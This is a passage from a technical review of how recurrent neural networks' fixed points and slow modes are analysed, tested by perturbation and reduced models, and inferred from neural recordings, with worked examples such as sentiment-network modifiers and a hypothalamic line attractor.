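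On the delayed-activation task, full-rank networks tolerated learning rates nearly 100 times as high as rank-one networks did, but they still got stuck at higher rates. In a stuck full-rank network trained to compare two cues, most units had not reached the flat parts of their S-curves, even though that is the usual explanation for vanishing gradients.

Dinc and colleagues instead argue that networks stay stuck because their outputs are confidently wrong. The rank-one networks' output is an S-curve with adjustable steepness c, and a gentler curve should restore some gradient. Of 100 networks trained with c = 10, 74 learned the task at some point, but 48 ended in the no-learning zone. When they lowered c in those 48, the gradient returned and average accuracy recovered. Lowering c also improved accuracy in full-rank networks, although setting it too low prevented lasting learning. These interventions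 are causal evidence about why networks stay stuck. The evidence that ghosts cause the earlier drop in loss is weaker, because in the trained networks the two were only observed to happen together.

### When delays produce slow points or limit cycles

Whether a network uses slow points or a limit cycle can change during training. Kurtkaya and colleagues followed a rank-two network as it learned a delay of 150 milliseconds. After the first jump in the loss, a line of slow points formed. The line then bent into a curve, and a limit cycle eventually replaced it. An analyst would have explained the network differently at each stage.

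They argue that limit cycles can be trained at larger learning rates than slow points. In their simplest model of a limit cycle, the output switches on after half a turn, and the only parameter is the frequency of rotation. When the delay and the response both last T, the gradient at the best frequency grows as T², while the distance to the flat part of the loss shrinks as 1/T. The critical learning rate therefore falls as T⁻³, or as T⁻² if the loss is averaged over time. For a slow point, or ghost, the gradient grows as T³ and the distance shrinks as T⁻², so the critical learning rate falls faster, as T⁻⁵, or as T⁻⁴ with the averaged loss. For long delays, some learning rates should therefore be low enough for a limit cycle but too high for slow points.

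To test this, Kurtkaya and colleagues report training more than 35,000 networks on delayed cue discrimination, using about 25,000 of them to compare mechanisms across delays and learning rates. Networks developed slow points at short delays and low learning rates, and limit cycles at longer delays or higher rates. At still longer delays or higher rates, they failed to learn. In a smaller experiment, where the task also required zero output after the response, no slow points appeared. Because the researchers set the delay, learning rate and task themselves, these results are causal evidence that those choices affect the mechanism. The effect of trial length almost disappeared in a version of the task that required no memory.

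The predicted exponents were less accurate. From about 5,000 networks, Kurtkaya and colleagues estimated a critical exponent of −2.40 for the original task and −1.57 for the version with the extra period of zero output. The first is within the range predicted for limit cycles, −2 to −3, but the second is outside it, even though that is the version that favours limit cycles. They regard the simple models as approximate bounds and expect networks with more dimensions to learn more efficient solutions.

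## Testing a fixed-point explanation by perturbation and reduced models

A map of fixed points and eigenvectors is a hypothesis about how a network works. Trained networks make it easy to test, because the analyst can set the state or the weights to any value and run the same trial again. Different tests can refute different parts of the hypothesis:

| Test | Result that counts against the explanation | What a pass leaves open |
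|---|---|---|
| Predict the trajectories of new trials | the state reaches the wrong place, or reaches it at the wrong time | whether a different explanation predicts them equally well |
| Push the state along or across an eigenvector | the push fades or grows at the wrong rate | whether the network uses that direction during the task |
| Remove a direction from the state or the weights | performance stays the same | whether the damage is specific to the proposed function |
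| Build a smaller model from the explanation alone | the model fails, or makes different mistakes from the network | whether the network works in the same way |

Earlier sections described several such tests, including the graded pulses in the three-bit memory network, the lesions in multitask networks and the switching linear systems. Removing a component shows whether the network needs it for the task, but this doesn't establish whether the proposed mechanism is enough to do the task, which a smaller model can test, and neither result implies the other.

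### Removing one mode from the state

In a non-normal network, it is easy to remove the wrong thing. Take the two-variable integrator from the section on eigenvectors, which stores a number along ρ = (1, 0) and has the selection vector s = (1, −1). A pulse that puts the state at (1, 0.8) has a lasting effect of 0.2. There are several ways to try to cancel it:

| What the analyst subtracts | New state | Lasting effect | Amount of the decaying mode |
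|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| the component along ρ | (0, 0.8) | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| the component along s | (0.9, 0.9) | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 ρ | (0.8, 0.8) | 0 | 0.8 |

Subtracting the component along the line makes the lasting effect four times as large and reverses its sign. Subtracting the component along s cancels the effect but also disturbs the other mode. To remove one mode without disturbing the others, the analyst has to subtract (ℓ · δ) r from δ, where ℓ and r are the mode's left and right eigenvectors, scaled so that ℓ · r = 1.

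Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, ran a careful version of this test on networks that solve puzzles by applying the same block of layers repeatedly. One of these networks stops when its state reaches a fixed point. Near that point, its slowest mode changes sign at every step as it decays. Park and Rusch took a state close to the fixed point and either kept its component along the mode's left eigenvector at full size, halved it or removed it. They then ran the unmodified network from the resulting state.

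Park and Rusch used the Jacobian at the fixed point to predict how the rest of the state would respond to removing the component, including side effects, without fitting anything to the runs that followed. The measured responses and the number of steps saved closely matched the predictions, and the decoded answer did not change. A second network, whose slow mode spirals, gave the same agreement. This is strong evidence that these modes delay settling, although they tested only cases where the oscillating mode was slower than everything else.

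The alternating mode is still useful. Suppressing it continuously from before the answer had stabilized worsened performance on the task. Whether a perturbation is harmful can therefore depend on when in the trial it is applied.

### Perturbations that land somewhere unusual

Setting a unit or a direction to zero is not always a neutral perturbation. In the one-unit memory with a held input of 0.3, the attractors are at −1.52 and 2.26 and the boundary is at −0.32. Resetting the state to zero erases the lower memory and preserves the upper one only because zero is on the upper side of the boundary. An analyst might wrongly conclude that only the lower memory depends on this unit.

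In a large network, the reset can also move the state to a region that it never reaches during the task. The resulting errors show how the network behaves there, which may have little to do with how it normally works. To guard against this, the analyst can check that the perturbed state is about as close to recorded states as those states are to each other, and that the response increases steadily as the perturbation grows from a small size.

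Silencing a unit also removes its direct contribution to the output. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem in a network that decides where on a track to stop. The test sets one neuron's recurrent output to zero but keeps its connections to the output layer, then measures how far the preferred stopping place moves. Any shift must come from the neuron's influence on other neurons.

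### How a sentiment network handles "not" and "very"

If the line attractor fully explained the sentiment networks described earlier, word order would hardly matter, because each word would move the state along the line by its own fixed amount. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, tested this by shuffling the words in Yelp reviews. The accuracy of their best network, a GRU, fell by about 4 percent, to near the level of a bag-of-words classifier, so the line attractor is not the whole explanation.

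To find the rest, they looked at how the network's sensitivity to a word depends on its state. If F is the update, h the state and x the next word, then

F(h, x) − F(h, 0) ≈ J_inp(h) x,

where J_inp(h) is the Jacobian with respect to the input, computed at h with zero input. This expands the update only in the input, so h does not have to be near a fixed point. The word's immediate effect on the verdict is w · J_inp(h) x, where w contains the readout weights.

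They first trained networks on an artificial language with words worth −2 to 2 points. One modifier, like "extremely", doubles the value of the next word, and another, like "not", reverses the sign of the next four. The network had to keep a running total, which it stored on a line attractor. The doubling modifier pushed the state off the line for one step, and the reversing modifier pushed it off for four. While the state was off the line, J_inp was different, so the next word had a different effect. The linear approximation captured about 92 percent of the full effect on the output.

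In a simplified version with one variable, z is the displacement from the line, and "good" adds 1 + z to the total. If "extremely" sets z to 1, "extremely good" adds 2. If "not" sets z to −2, "not good" subtracts 1. A modifier's effect ends when z decays to zero, so the decay rate determines how many words the modifier affects.

In the artificial-language network, the effect of "extremely" depended on a mode that decayed almost immediately, and the effect of "not" depended on an oscillating pair of modes. Removing the modifier state's component along the left eigenvector of the fast-decaying mode eliminated the effect of "extremely" on "bad", and doing the same for the oscillating pair eliminated the effect of "not". A search for only slow modes would have missed the mode involved in "extremely".

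For real reviews, nobody knew in advance which words would act as modifiers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo started the GRU at a point on the line, fed it each of the 10,000 most common words in turn, and measured how much J_inp changed. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" produced large changes, but so did "worst" and "poisoning". A large change therefore only marks a word as a candidate modifier, and a further test is needed to show what the word does.

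A further test used a "barcode" for each candidate word, a list of how much that word changes the effects of 100 positive and 100 negative words. The values for "the" were close to zero. "Extremely" strengthened both sets of words, while "not" made positive words more negative and negative words more positive.

A plane perpendicular to the line attractor accounted for 96.2 percent of the variance in the states that followed modifier words. Displacements in the plane decayed with average time constants of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. The network's response to "stars" depended mainly on displacement in the faster-decaying direction, and "zero" and "five" moved the state only along that direction, which fits their use in phrases like "zero stars". None of this was visible in the two directions in which the network's overall activity varied most.

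### Removing the modifier directions

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed the modifier directions, three in this test, from the state after every word. The network stopped responding to "not" and "extremely" in their example sentences but still added up the other words correctly. Over the whole test set, accuracy fell by about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect.

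The random directions are a weak control. On average, three random directions contain 3/N of the squared length of a vector with N components, which is less than 2 percent in this network. Removing almost any three directions along which the state varies substantially would do more damage. A stricter control would remove other directions along which the state varies by a similar amount. The example sentences are better evidence because they show that the damage was limited to the proposed function.

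They used similar tests to explain why the first and last words of a review count for more. The learned starting state is far from the line and has a barcode like that of an intensifier. Removing its modifier components reduced the number of correctly classified reviews by 68 in the test set and 1,150 in the training set. At the end of a review, the latest words have an extra effect that has not yet decayed. Adding 50 blank tokens lets this effect decay, and it reduced the number of correctly classified reviews by 20 in the test set and 1,000 in the training set.

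The loss of 20 test reviews is the net result of some verdicts improving and others getting worse. If more than 100 verdicts changed, a difference of 20 would be within two standard errors of zero. The evidence for the end effect therefore comes mostly from the training reviews.

### Giving the mechanism to a simpler model

If modifiers explain the GRU's advantage, a bag-of-words model with modifiers should catch up with it. In the simplest version that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built, a modifier m that occurred k words earlier changes the weight β of the current word to

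β (1 + αₘ e^(−k/τₘ)),

where αₘ is the strength of the modifier and τₘ its time constant. A more flexible version gives the modifiers their own sets of word weights. The full model also includes the effects at the beginning and end of a review.

| Model | Yelp accuracy | Share of the GRU's advantage regained on Yelp | IMDB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 0% | 89.47% |
| Modifiers that rescale the existing weights | 94.76% | 52% | 89.90% |
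| Modifiers with their own weights | 95.40% | 81% | 90.68% |
| Full model | 95.63% | 91% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 100% | 89.63% |

The second row is the most impressive because that model, with 400 modifier words, has only 800 more parameters than the bag of words and regains half of the GRU's advantage. The full model has about six times as many parameters as the bag of words, so some of its improvement may come from its greater flexibility.

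The IMDB results show the limits of this test. The full model improves on the bag of words by eight times as much as the GRU does, so it can't be making the same decisions as the GRU. The reduced models learned their parameters from the reviews, not from the GRU, so their accuracy shows only that modifiers are useful for the task. The evidence that the GRU trained on Yelp uses modifiers comes from the removal tests. A stricter test would take the reduced model's weights and time constants from the GRU's Jacobians and compare the two models' predictions on individual reviews.

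### Which directions in the weights matter

The same kind of removal can be applied to the weights. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained 20 networks of 100 units each on the context-dependent integration task and another 20 on a sine-wave task. Fewer than ten directions accounted for over 95 percent of the variance in activity, but the weight matrix W was not low-dimensional.

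Krause and colleagues first rebuilt W from the components with the largest singular values. Two example networks, one for each task, needed 88 and 86 of the 100 components to perform acceptably, defined as an error of up to four times the original. Adding a component sometimes made performance worse. On one set of trials, a network worked with 60 components, but with 61 every trajectory went to the same choice. The extra component had slightly changed the motion near the start of the trial, and nothing later corrected the mistake.

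They therefore ranked directions by their effect on the local motion. Removing a unit vector a from the output side of the weights gives

Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW).

The effect of removing a direction at a given state is the distance between the next states of the original and reduced networks. The analysis found the direction with the largest effect at each of more than 100 states along the average trajectories, then combined these directions, weighted by effect, into a single ranked list of operative dimensions.

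The ranking measures how much of the recurrent input lies along each direction. If r is the vector of firing rates, removing a direction a changes the recurrent input by a(a · Wr), so the effect is proportional to |a · Wr|. This is largest when a points along Wr and zero when a is perpendicular to it. For example, if Wr = (3, 4), removing (0.6, 0.8) has an effect of 5, removing (1, 0) has an effect of 3, and removing (0.8, −0.6) has no effect. The operative dimensions are therefore the principal components of the recurrent input along the trajectories, calculated without subtracting the mean.

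Far fewer of these directions were enough to restore the original performance:

| Task | Directions on the output side of W | Directions on the input side of W |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 15 | 27 |
| Sine waves | 29 | 41 |

When activity is low-dimensional, few directions are likely to be needed, because Wr cannot span more dimensions than r does. Less obviously, the small errors from the discarded directions do not build up and send the state elsewhere. A direction can also rank highly without contributing to the decision, if it carries strong recurrent input in every trial. Krause and colleagues acknowledge that trajectories may include motion that is not functionally relevant.

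The choice of states also matters. Directions chosen at random states, or at too few states along the trajectories, worked much less well. Directions found in one context of the integration task performed poorly in the other, but those found in trials with one choice worked fairly well for the other choice. This fits the separate line attractors that Mante and colleagues found for the two contexts.

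### Low-rank fits and predicted lesions

Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, trained a new low-rank network to reproduce the firing rates of each unit in the original, instead of removing parts of W. For a context-dependent decision task, a rank-one network closely matched a full-rank network. Truncating the original weights required rank 4 or 5 for a similar match, and a much higher rank in networks trained with other settings. A task that requires comparing two stimuli across a delay needed a rank-two network. The fitted networks also performed the tasks through the original readout weights, although the fitting had not used the task outputs.

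The units in the two networks correspond one to one, so researchers can use the rank-one network to predict how silencing specific units will affect the full-rank one. In the rank-one network, Valente and colleagues identified two groups of units with strong inputs from the context cues. Each cue moves the groups to different parts of the S-curve, which changes how strongly they respond to evidence. Silencing either group in the rank-one network impaired performance in only one context, which was different for each group. Silencing the same units in the full-rank network had the same effects, even though the groups were not apparent in that network's input weights.

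This was a risky prediction, and it succeeded. The experiment supports a claim about which units the network depends on in each context. Valente and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that the original network relies on the mechanism they identified. But a rank-one network can only use input modulation, while a full-rank network can also change its selection vector, and losing the units that respond to a context cue could disrupt either mechanism. To tell them apart, the analyst has to compute the full-rank network's selection vector in each context.

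A fitted network can reproduce trajectories closely without accurately recovering the weights behind them, which is another reason for caution. Valente and colleagues fitted low-rank networks to the trajectories of other low-rank networks, whose weights were known, and compared the part of the weights that, in theory, produces the dynamics. The correlation between original and fitted weights was 0.99 for the context task but only 0.63 for the delayed comparison task, even though the fit for the latter explained 98 percent of the variation in the trajectories.

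### A network distilled into two variables

In *Reverse-engineering Recurrent Neural Network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2020) reduced a network even further. In each trial of their task, a noisy stimulus appears on the left or right. One side is more likely for a block of 20 to 100 trials, and then the other side becomes more likely. Doing the task well requires inferring both which side the stimulus is on and which side is more likely in the current block. Two directions accounted for 89 percent of the variance in the activity of their 50-unit network.

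They trained a two-unit network to reproduce the large network's motion along two directions, one for its belief about the stimulus (y) and one for its belief about the block (b). With L and R as the left and right observations, and leaving out a small feedback term, the result was

y → tanh(0.54y + 0.31b − 0.19L + 0.20R)
b → tanh(0.19y + 0.84b − 0.04L + 0.04R).

With no input, the reduced model's only fixed point is at zero, with eigenvalues 0.975 and 0.405. The slow mode, which has a time constant of about 40 steps, approximates the line attractor that Schaeffer and colleagues describe in the large network. A right observation of size 1 initially moves b by 0.04, but b reaches about 0.086 three steps later because y feeds into it.

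This coupling explains one of the large network's faults. The network cannot update one belief without affecting the other, so its belief about the block reacts more strongly to single trials than an ideal observer's does. An explanation that reproduces a network's mistakes is more convincing than one that reproduces only its successes, because many mechanisms can give correct answers.

For the same reason, the two-unit network's accuracy is weak evidence that it copies the original faithfully. It scored 86.87 percent and the original 85.50, so the two must disagree on at least 1.37 percent of trials. Schaeffer and colleagues could also adjust the length of its readout vector, which affects the score. The close match between the trajectories is better evidence.

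A two-unit network trained directly on the task failed to recognize blocks, even after four times as many training steps. A small network's failure to learn a task therefore does not show that the large network needs more variables.

### Features with no demonstrated role

An analysis can find a clear structure that the network does not need. *Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability research should study how structures arise during training, gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond to only one class of input. Later work found that this selectivity harmed performance and was a side effect of training, although it had seemed a promising way to understand the classifiers.

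Schaeffer and colleagues could read the block from the large network's activity with 82.6 percent accuracy, which shows that the information is present but not that the network uses the direction in state space that encodes it. One could test this directly by pushing the state along the block direction just before a trial with no visible stimulus. According to the two-unit model, a push of 0.1 should move the stimulus belief by about 0.03 in the next step and make the network more likely to choose the side it was pushed toward.

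## Whether fixed points of models fitted to data belong to the source system

The tests in the previous section require access to a network's state and weights, but a neuroscientist studying a mouse usually has only a recording of some of its neurons. The common approach is to train a model to reproduce the recording, find the model's fixed points, and attribute them to the brain.

A latent model fitted to neural recordings has a hidden state z that follows dz/dt = f(z, u), where u is the input, and a readout n = g(z) that converts the state into firing rates. Training compares these rates with the recorded activity to estimate f, g, z and often u.

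Even a perfect fit does not determine the model's coordinates. If w = h(z) is a smooth, reversible change of coordinates, a model written in w can predict the same rates. Its fixed points correspond one to one with the original ones, and the Jacobian A at each fixed point becomes HAH⁻¹, where H is the matrix of derivatives of h at that point. The eigenvalues therefore stay the same, but distances and the angles between eigenvectors can change. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which data that include interventions determine the latent dynamics up to an affine map. One condition is that no two states produce the same activity. Removing the stimulating electrodes from the data, as the study does with human recordings, can violate this condition even if the full set of electrodes satisfies it.

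### What a good fit leaves open

If the readout ignores part of the state, a fitted model can have extra fixed points that don't affect its predictions. The one-unit memory dz/dt = −z + 2 tanh(z) has three fixed points. If a fitted model adds a variable w with dw/dt = w − w³, which the readout ignores, its predictions stay the same, but it has nine fixed points, four of them attractors.

*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* calls this failure feature invention and offers a way to look for it without knowing the true system. Its cycle-consistency score measures how well a linear map can recover the model's latent state from the firing rates the model predicts. In the example, w could not be recovered. The paper fitted 30 models, with 3 to 64 latent dimensions, to simulated spikes from a three-bit memory network. The smallest models fitted poorly, and among the larger ones feature invention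 increased with model size. Cycle-consistency closely tracked a measure that used the true states, so it is a useful warning sign for real recordings. But because the map is linear, the score can also penalize a model that represents the right dynamics in curved coordinates.

When the inputs are unknown, a model can also fit the data well but have the wrong fixed points. The model dz/dt = u can reproduce any smooth trajectory if u equals the trajectory's velocity at each moment. With u = 0, every state of this model is a fixed point, regardless of the source system. In the benchmark's tests, several versions of LFADS, which infers inputs together with dynamics, produced nearly the same latent activity as the true three-bit network. Some versions inferred inputs that resembled the real pulses, while others inferred inputs that resembled the network's stored state. Only the versions with accurate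 inputs had the expected fixed points. A stronger penalty on the inferred inputs improved their accuracy until the model began to fit poorly, but the benchmark has no measure of input accuracy that works when the true inputs are unknown.

The data cannot constrain the flow in places the system never visits. In *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022) fitted models to spikes simulated from three-variable chaotic systems. All the models missed a fixed point of the Rössler system that lay far from the trajectories, and all had difficulty recovering the central fixed point of the Lorenz system, which few trajectories approach. A saddle that controls a rare switch could be just as hard to recover from a recording with few switches.

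### A partly observed chain that looks like an attractor

Unrecorded neurons can turn a source with no slow modes into a model with one. Consider a chain of D units in which each unit receives input only from the next one along:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂ + noise
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₃ + noise
…
dx_D/dt = −x_D + noise.

No unit in the chain feeds back to an earlier one, so the Jacobian is triangular and every eigenvalue is −1. The chain has no slow mode, but it is highly non-normal, and a disturbance at its far end takes about D time units to reach x₁.

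Now suppose we record only x₁ and fit dx₁/dt = λx₁ + noise. When x₁ is high, x₂ is usually high too and helps to keep it there. The model has no x₂, so the fit attributes this support to x₁ itself. If the noise is independent and equally strong in every unit, a long enough recording gives a time constant of

−1/λ = Σₖ C(2k, k)/4ᵏ, with k running from 0 to D − 1,

which is close to 2√(D/π) for long chains.

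| Units in the chain | True eigenvalues | Fitted eigenvalue | Fitted time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | all −1 | −0.67 | 1.5 |
| 10 | all −1 | −0.28 | 3.5 |
| 100 | all −1 | −0.089 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | all −1 | −0.028 | 35.7 |

Recording both x₁ and x₂ in the chain of 100 gives a fitted model with time constants of 10.9 and 1.02. These look like one slow attracting mode and one fast one, as an analyst would expect from an approximate line attractor. More data would not help, because these time constants are the values for an unlimited recording.

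Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, found the same problem in simulated networks that add up an input over time. One network used a line attractor, and the other used a chain of activity patterns across many neurons, with extra connections from each pattern to the last. They recorded 5 percent of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five latent dimensions to the recorded activity. Both fitted models matched that activity very well and had a single slow mode.

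Qian and colleagues measured how distinct the slow mode was with a score from Nair and colleagues' *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023). The score is log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ is the longest time constant and τ₂ the second longest. A value above 1 counts as evidence for an approximate line attractor. The fits to both networks scored above 6, so τ₁ was more than 64 times τ₂. The two-unit fit described above scores 3.4.

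The false attractors came from non-normal sources, including low-rank ones. When the source had symmetric weights, the fitted models had a line attractor if and only if the source did. In nonlinear networks, Qian and colleagues also found spurious limit cycles and stable fixed points, and changing the fitting method did not prevent mismatches. A slow mode in a fitted model is therefore good evidence for an attractor only if the researcher has reason to rule out a non-normal source.

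Sparse recording also adds random error. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) considers an idealized case in which the analyst knows the true equations and how each recorded neuron relates to the latent state. It reports that the reconstructed dynamics can still differ widely from the true dynamics if the recorded neurons are a very small sample.

### Too many latent dimensions, or too few

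In a GRU, adding latent dimensions is the only way to make the dynamics more flexible. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) instead computes the velocity with a separate network, so even a three-variable model can have complicated dynamics. On data from the three-variable Arneodo system, Versteeg and colleagues found that a GRU needed ten dimensions to fit as well as a three-dimensional neural ODE. The true states explained 94 percent of the variance in the neural ODE's latent activity, but at most 69 percent in GRUs of any size.

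They then paired each fixed point of the fitted models with a true one and compared the eigenvalues. Those of the small neural ODEs matched well overall. The large GRUs fitted the data accurately, but their fixed points had many extra attracting directions, which let the model start a trial far from the usual trajectories and then converge to them. An analyst might take these extra directions as evidence that the source strongly corrects disturbances, when they are only a property of the model.

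Choosing the dimension that fits best does not reliably solve this problem. On the Lorenz data, models with five and ten dimensions fitted substantially better than those with the correct three. Choosing the smallest adequate dimension has the opposite risk, because a model with few units cannot contain a long chain and can only produce a long memory with a large eigenvalue. It is safer to report which fixed points and time constants persist across a range of dimensions.

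### Comparing true and inferred fixed points by eye

*JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) fitted recurrent networks to activity from many conditions at once. A second network, the hypernetwork, converts a short vector for each trial into the weights of a low-rank recurrent network. Training adjusts both the vectors and the hypernetwork, so trials with similar dynamics can share structure.

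Jamkhandi and colleagues tested whether JEDI could recover the fixed points of a network trained on MemoryPro, the delayed-response task described earlier. They fitted JEDI to 2,880 simulated trials covering 36 directions and four task periods, with an R² of 0.94. The fitted models' fixed points resembled the original network's central point and ring, but this comparison was qualitative and relied on plots along a few principal components. They do not report how many points matched, how far apart the points were or whether their eigenvalues agreed.

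The plots also combine fixed points from different models, because JEDI generates separate weights for each trial. If each of 36 models had one attractor, for the direction in its own trial, the attractors would form a ring when plotted together, even though no single model could store an arbitrary angle. Finding a whole ring with the weights from one delay-period trial would be much stronger evidence that JEDI had recovered the original memory.

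Jamkhandi and colleagues next applied the method to 117 neurons in monkey motor cortex during 160 reaches to eight targets. The stable fixed points clustered by reach direction, and the neural trajectories ended at them. They interpret this as evidence that reaching dynamics move towards stable attractors. However, each reach ended with the monkey holding still at the target. When the activity settles, a model fitted separately to each trial, with inputs that don't change, has to slow down too, even if the activity settled because the brain's inputs changed. They acknowledge that partial observation could lead to inferring the wrong mechanism, but their test on simulated data did not address this.

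### The hypothalamic line attractor

Work on aggression in mice has gone further by following a fitted model with direct intervention. Nair and colleagues recorded calcium signals, an indirect measure of activity, from neurons in the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, where stimulation can trigger attacks. They fitted recurrent switching linear systems to recordings from male mice as they met other mice. The models had one dimension with a time constant of more than 50 seconds, and activity moved along it as the encounters became more aggressive. Mice whose models had longer time constants also tended to be more aggressive.

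The same analysis found no line attractor in the medial preoptic area during mating, so it does not find one in every recording. But the first region could still contain a chain, since a partly observed chain can produce the same kind of slow mode. Long-lasting input from elsewhere, such as a response to the other mouse's smell, could also keep the activity high.

Vinograd and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested the attractor by activating chosen neurons with light. They found similar dynamics in mice that watched other mice fight while being held still, which allowed them to image and stimulate individual neurons. Stimulating neurons that contributed to the slow dimension produced activity that outlasted each pulse and added up across pulses. When stimulation pushed the activity off the line, it quickly returned. A fitted model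 alone cannot provide this evidence, and a persistent sensory input would not readily explain why activity added up across pulses.

The result is harder to explain with a chain, but how much harder depends on which neurons the light activates. In the 100-unit chain above, a pulse to x₁ alone falls to 0.7 percent of its initial size after five time units, whereas the model fitted to x₁ predicts that 64 percent would remain. Raising all 100 units equally, however, would leave x₁ at about 98 percent of its new level after 80 time units, much as in a line attractor. Qian and colleagues therefore consider it an open question how precisely a stimulus must be targeted to distinguish the two mechanisms.

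Vinograd and colleagues also stimulated single cells and found selective functional connections among the neurons that contributed to the attractor. This favours recurrent excitation over a one-way chain, although such measurements can include indirect effects through other cells. In their network models, dense connections combined with slow chemical transmission reproduced the findings best. Some of the persistence may therefore come from slow synapses, which a model with only fast firing-rate variables could reproduce only through slow recurrent dynamics.

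*Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Hu et al., 2024) reanalysed hypothalamic recordings from the first study. It models the flow f with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The model favours flows that are nearly linear within each region and change smoothly between them, which avoids the false oscillations that ordinary switching systems can produce at boundaries. Because the fit gives a distribution over flows, the analyst can calculate the probability that the speed at a given state is below some cutoff.

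The reanalysis again found dynamics resembling a line attractor, so the result is less likely to have come from abrupt switches in the earlier model. It also added a map of where slow points were likely. The uncertainty still depends on the model's assumptions, including its number of latent dimensions and its treatment of unrecorded neurons. In the chain example, a longer recording would reduce the uncertainty in the fitted eigenvalue, but the eigenvalue would still be wrong.

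### Strengthening the inference

Researchers can refit the model from several random seeds and match the fixed points across fits. A point that appears in only some fits may depend more on the optimization than on the data. Agreement between fits is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the fits may share the same bias. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) trained models on the current and voltage of a simulated neuron with known equations. Adding more current branches to the models made the fits vary less but did not establish that the models had recovered the neuron's dynamics.

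An estimate of uncertainty in the flow shows which fixed points the data support, given the model. If a method does not provide one, the variation in the flow across refits to resampled trials can be a rough substitute. Versteeg and colleagues recommend restricting fixed-point analysis to regions with plenty of nearby data.

A recovery test runs the whole analysis on simulated data from a known system. It is most useful when it includes the main rival explanations. For a claimed line attractor, this means simulating both a line attractor and a non-normal chain, with the same number of recorded neurons, noise, inputs and trial length as the real experiment. If the analysis finds a line attractor in both simulations, finding one in the real recording does not distinguish between the two explanations. A test using noiseless simulations with every neuron recorded would miss this problem.

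Knowing the wiring can also help a fitted model recover the source system's dynamics. In a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compared an unconstrained model with one that received a list of possible connections between two groups of neurons, but not their strengths. The unconstrained model largely replaced the true input from one group with false recurrent dynamics inside the other, while the constrained model recovered the sign and approximate size of the connections. When the models relaxed from an extreme state, the unconstrained one oscillated and decayed at the wrong rates, while the constrained one closely followed the true system.

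The same kind of push can test a model of a real brain if researchers fit the model to unperturbed activity and record its predictions before intervening. Qian and colleagues cite such an experiment by O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues, who used light to perturb activity in monkey motor cortex. Models with unrestricted weights did not readily predict the response, but low-rank models captured the activity's rapid return to a low-dimensional set of states.
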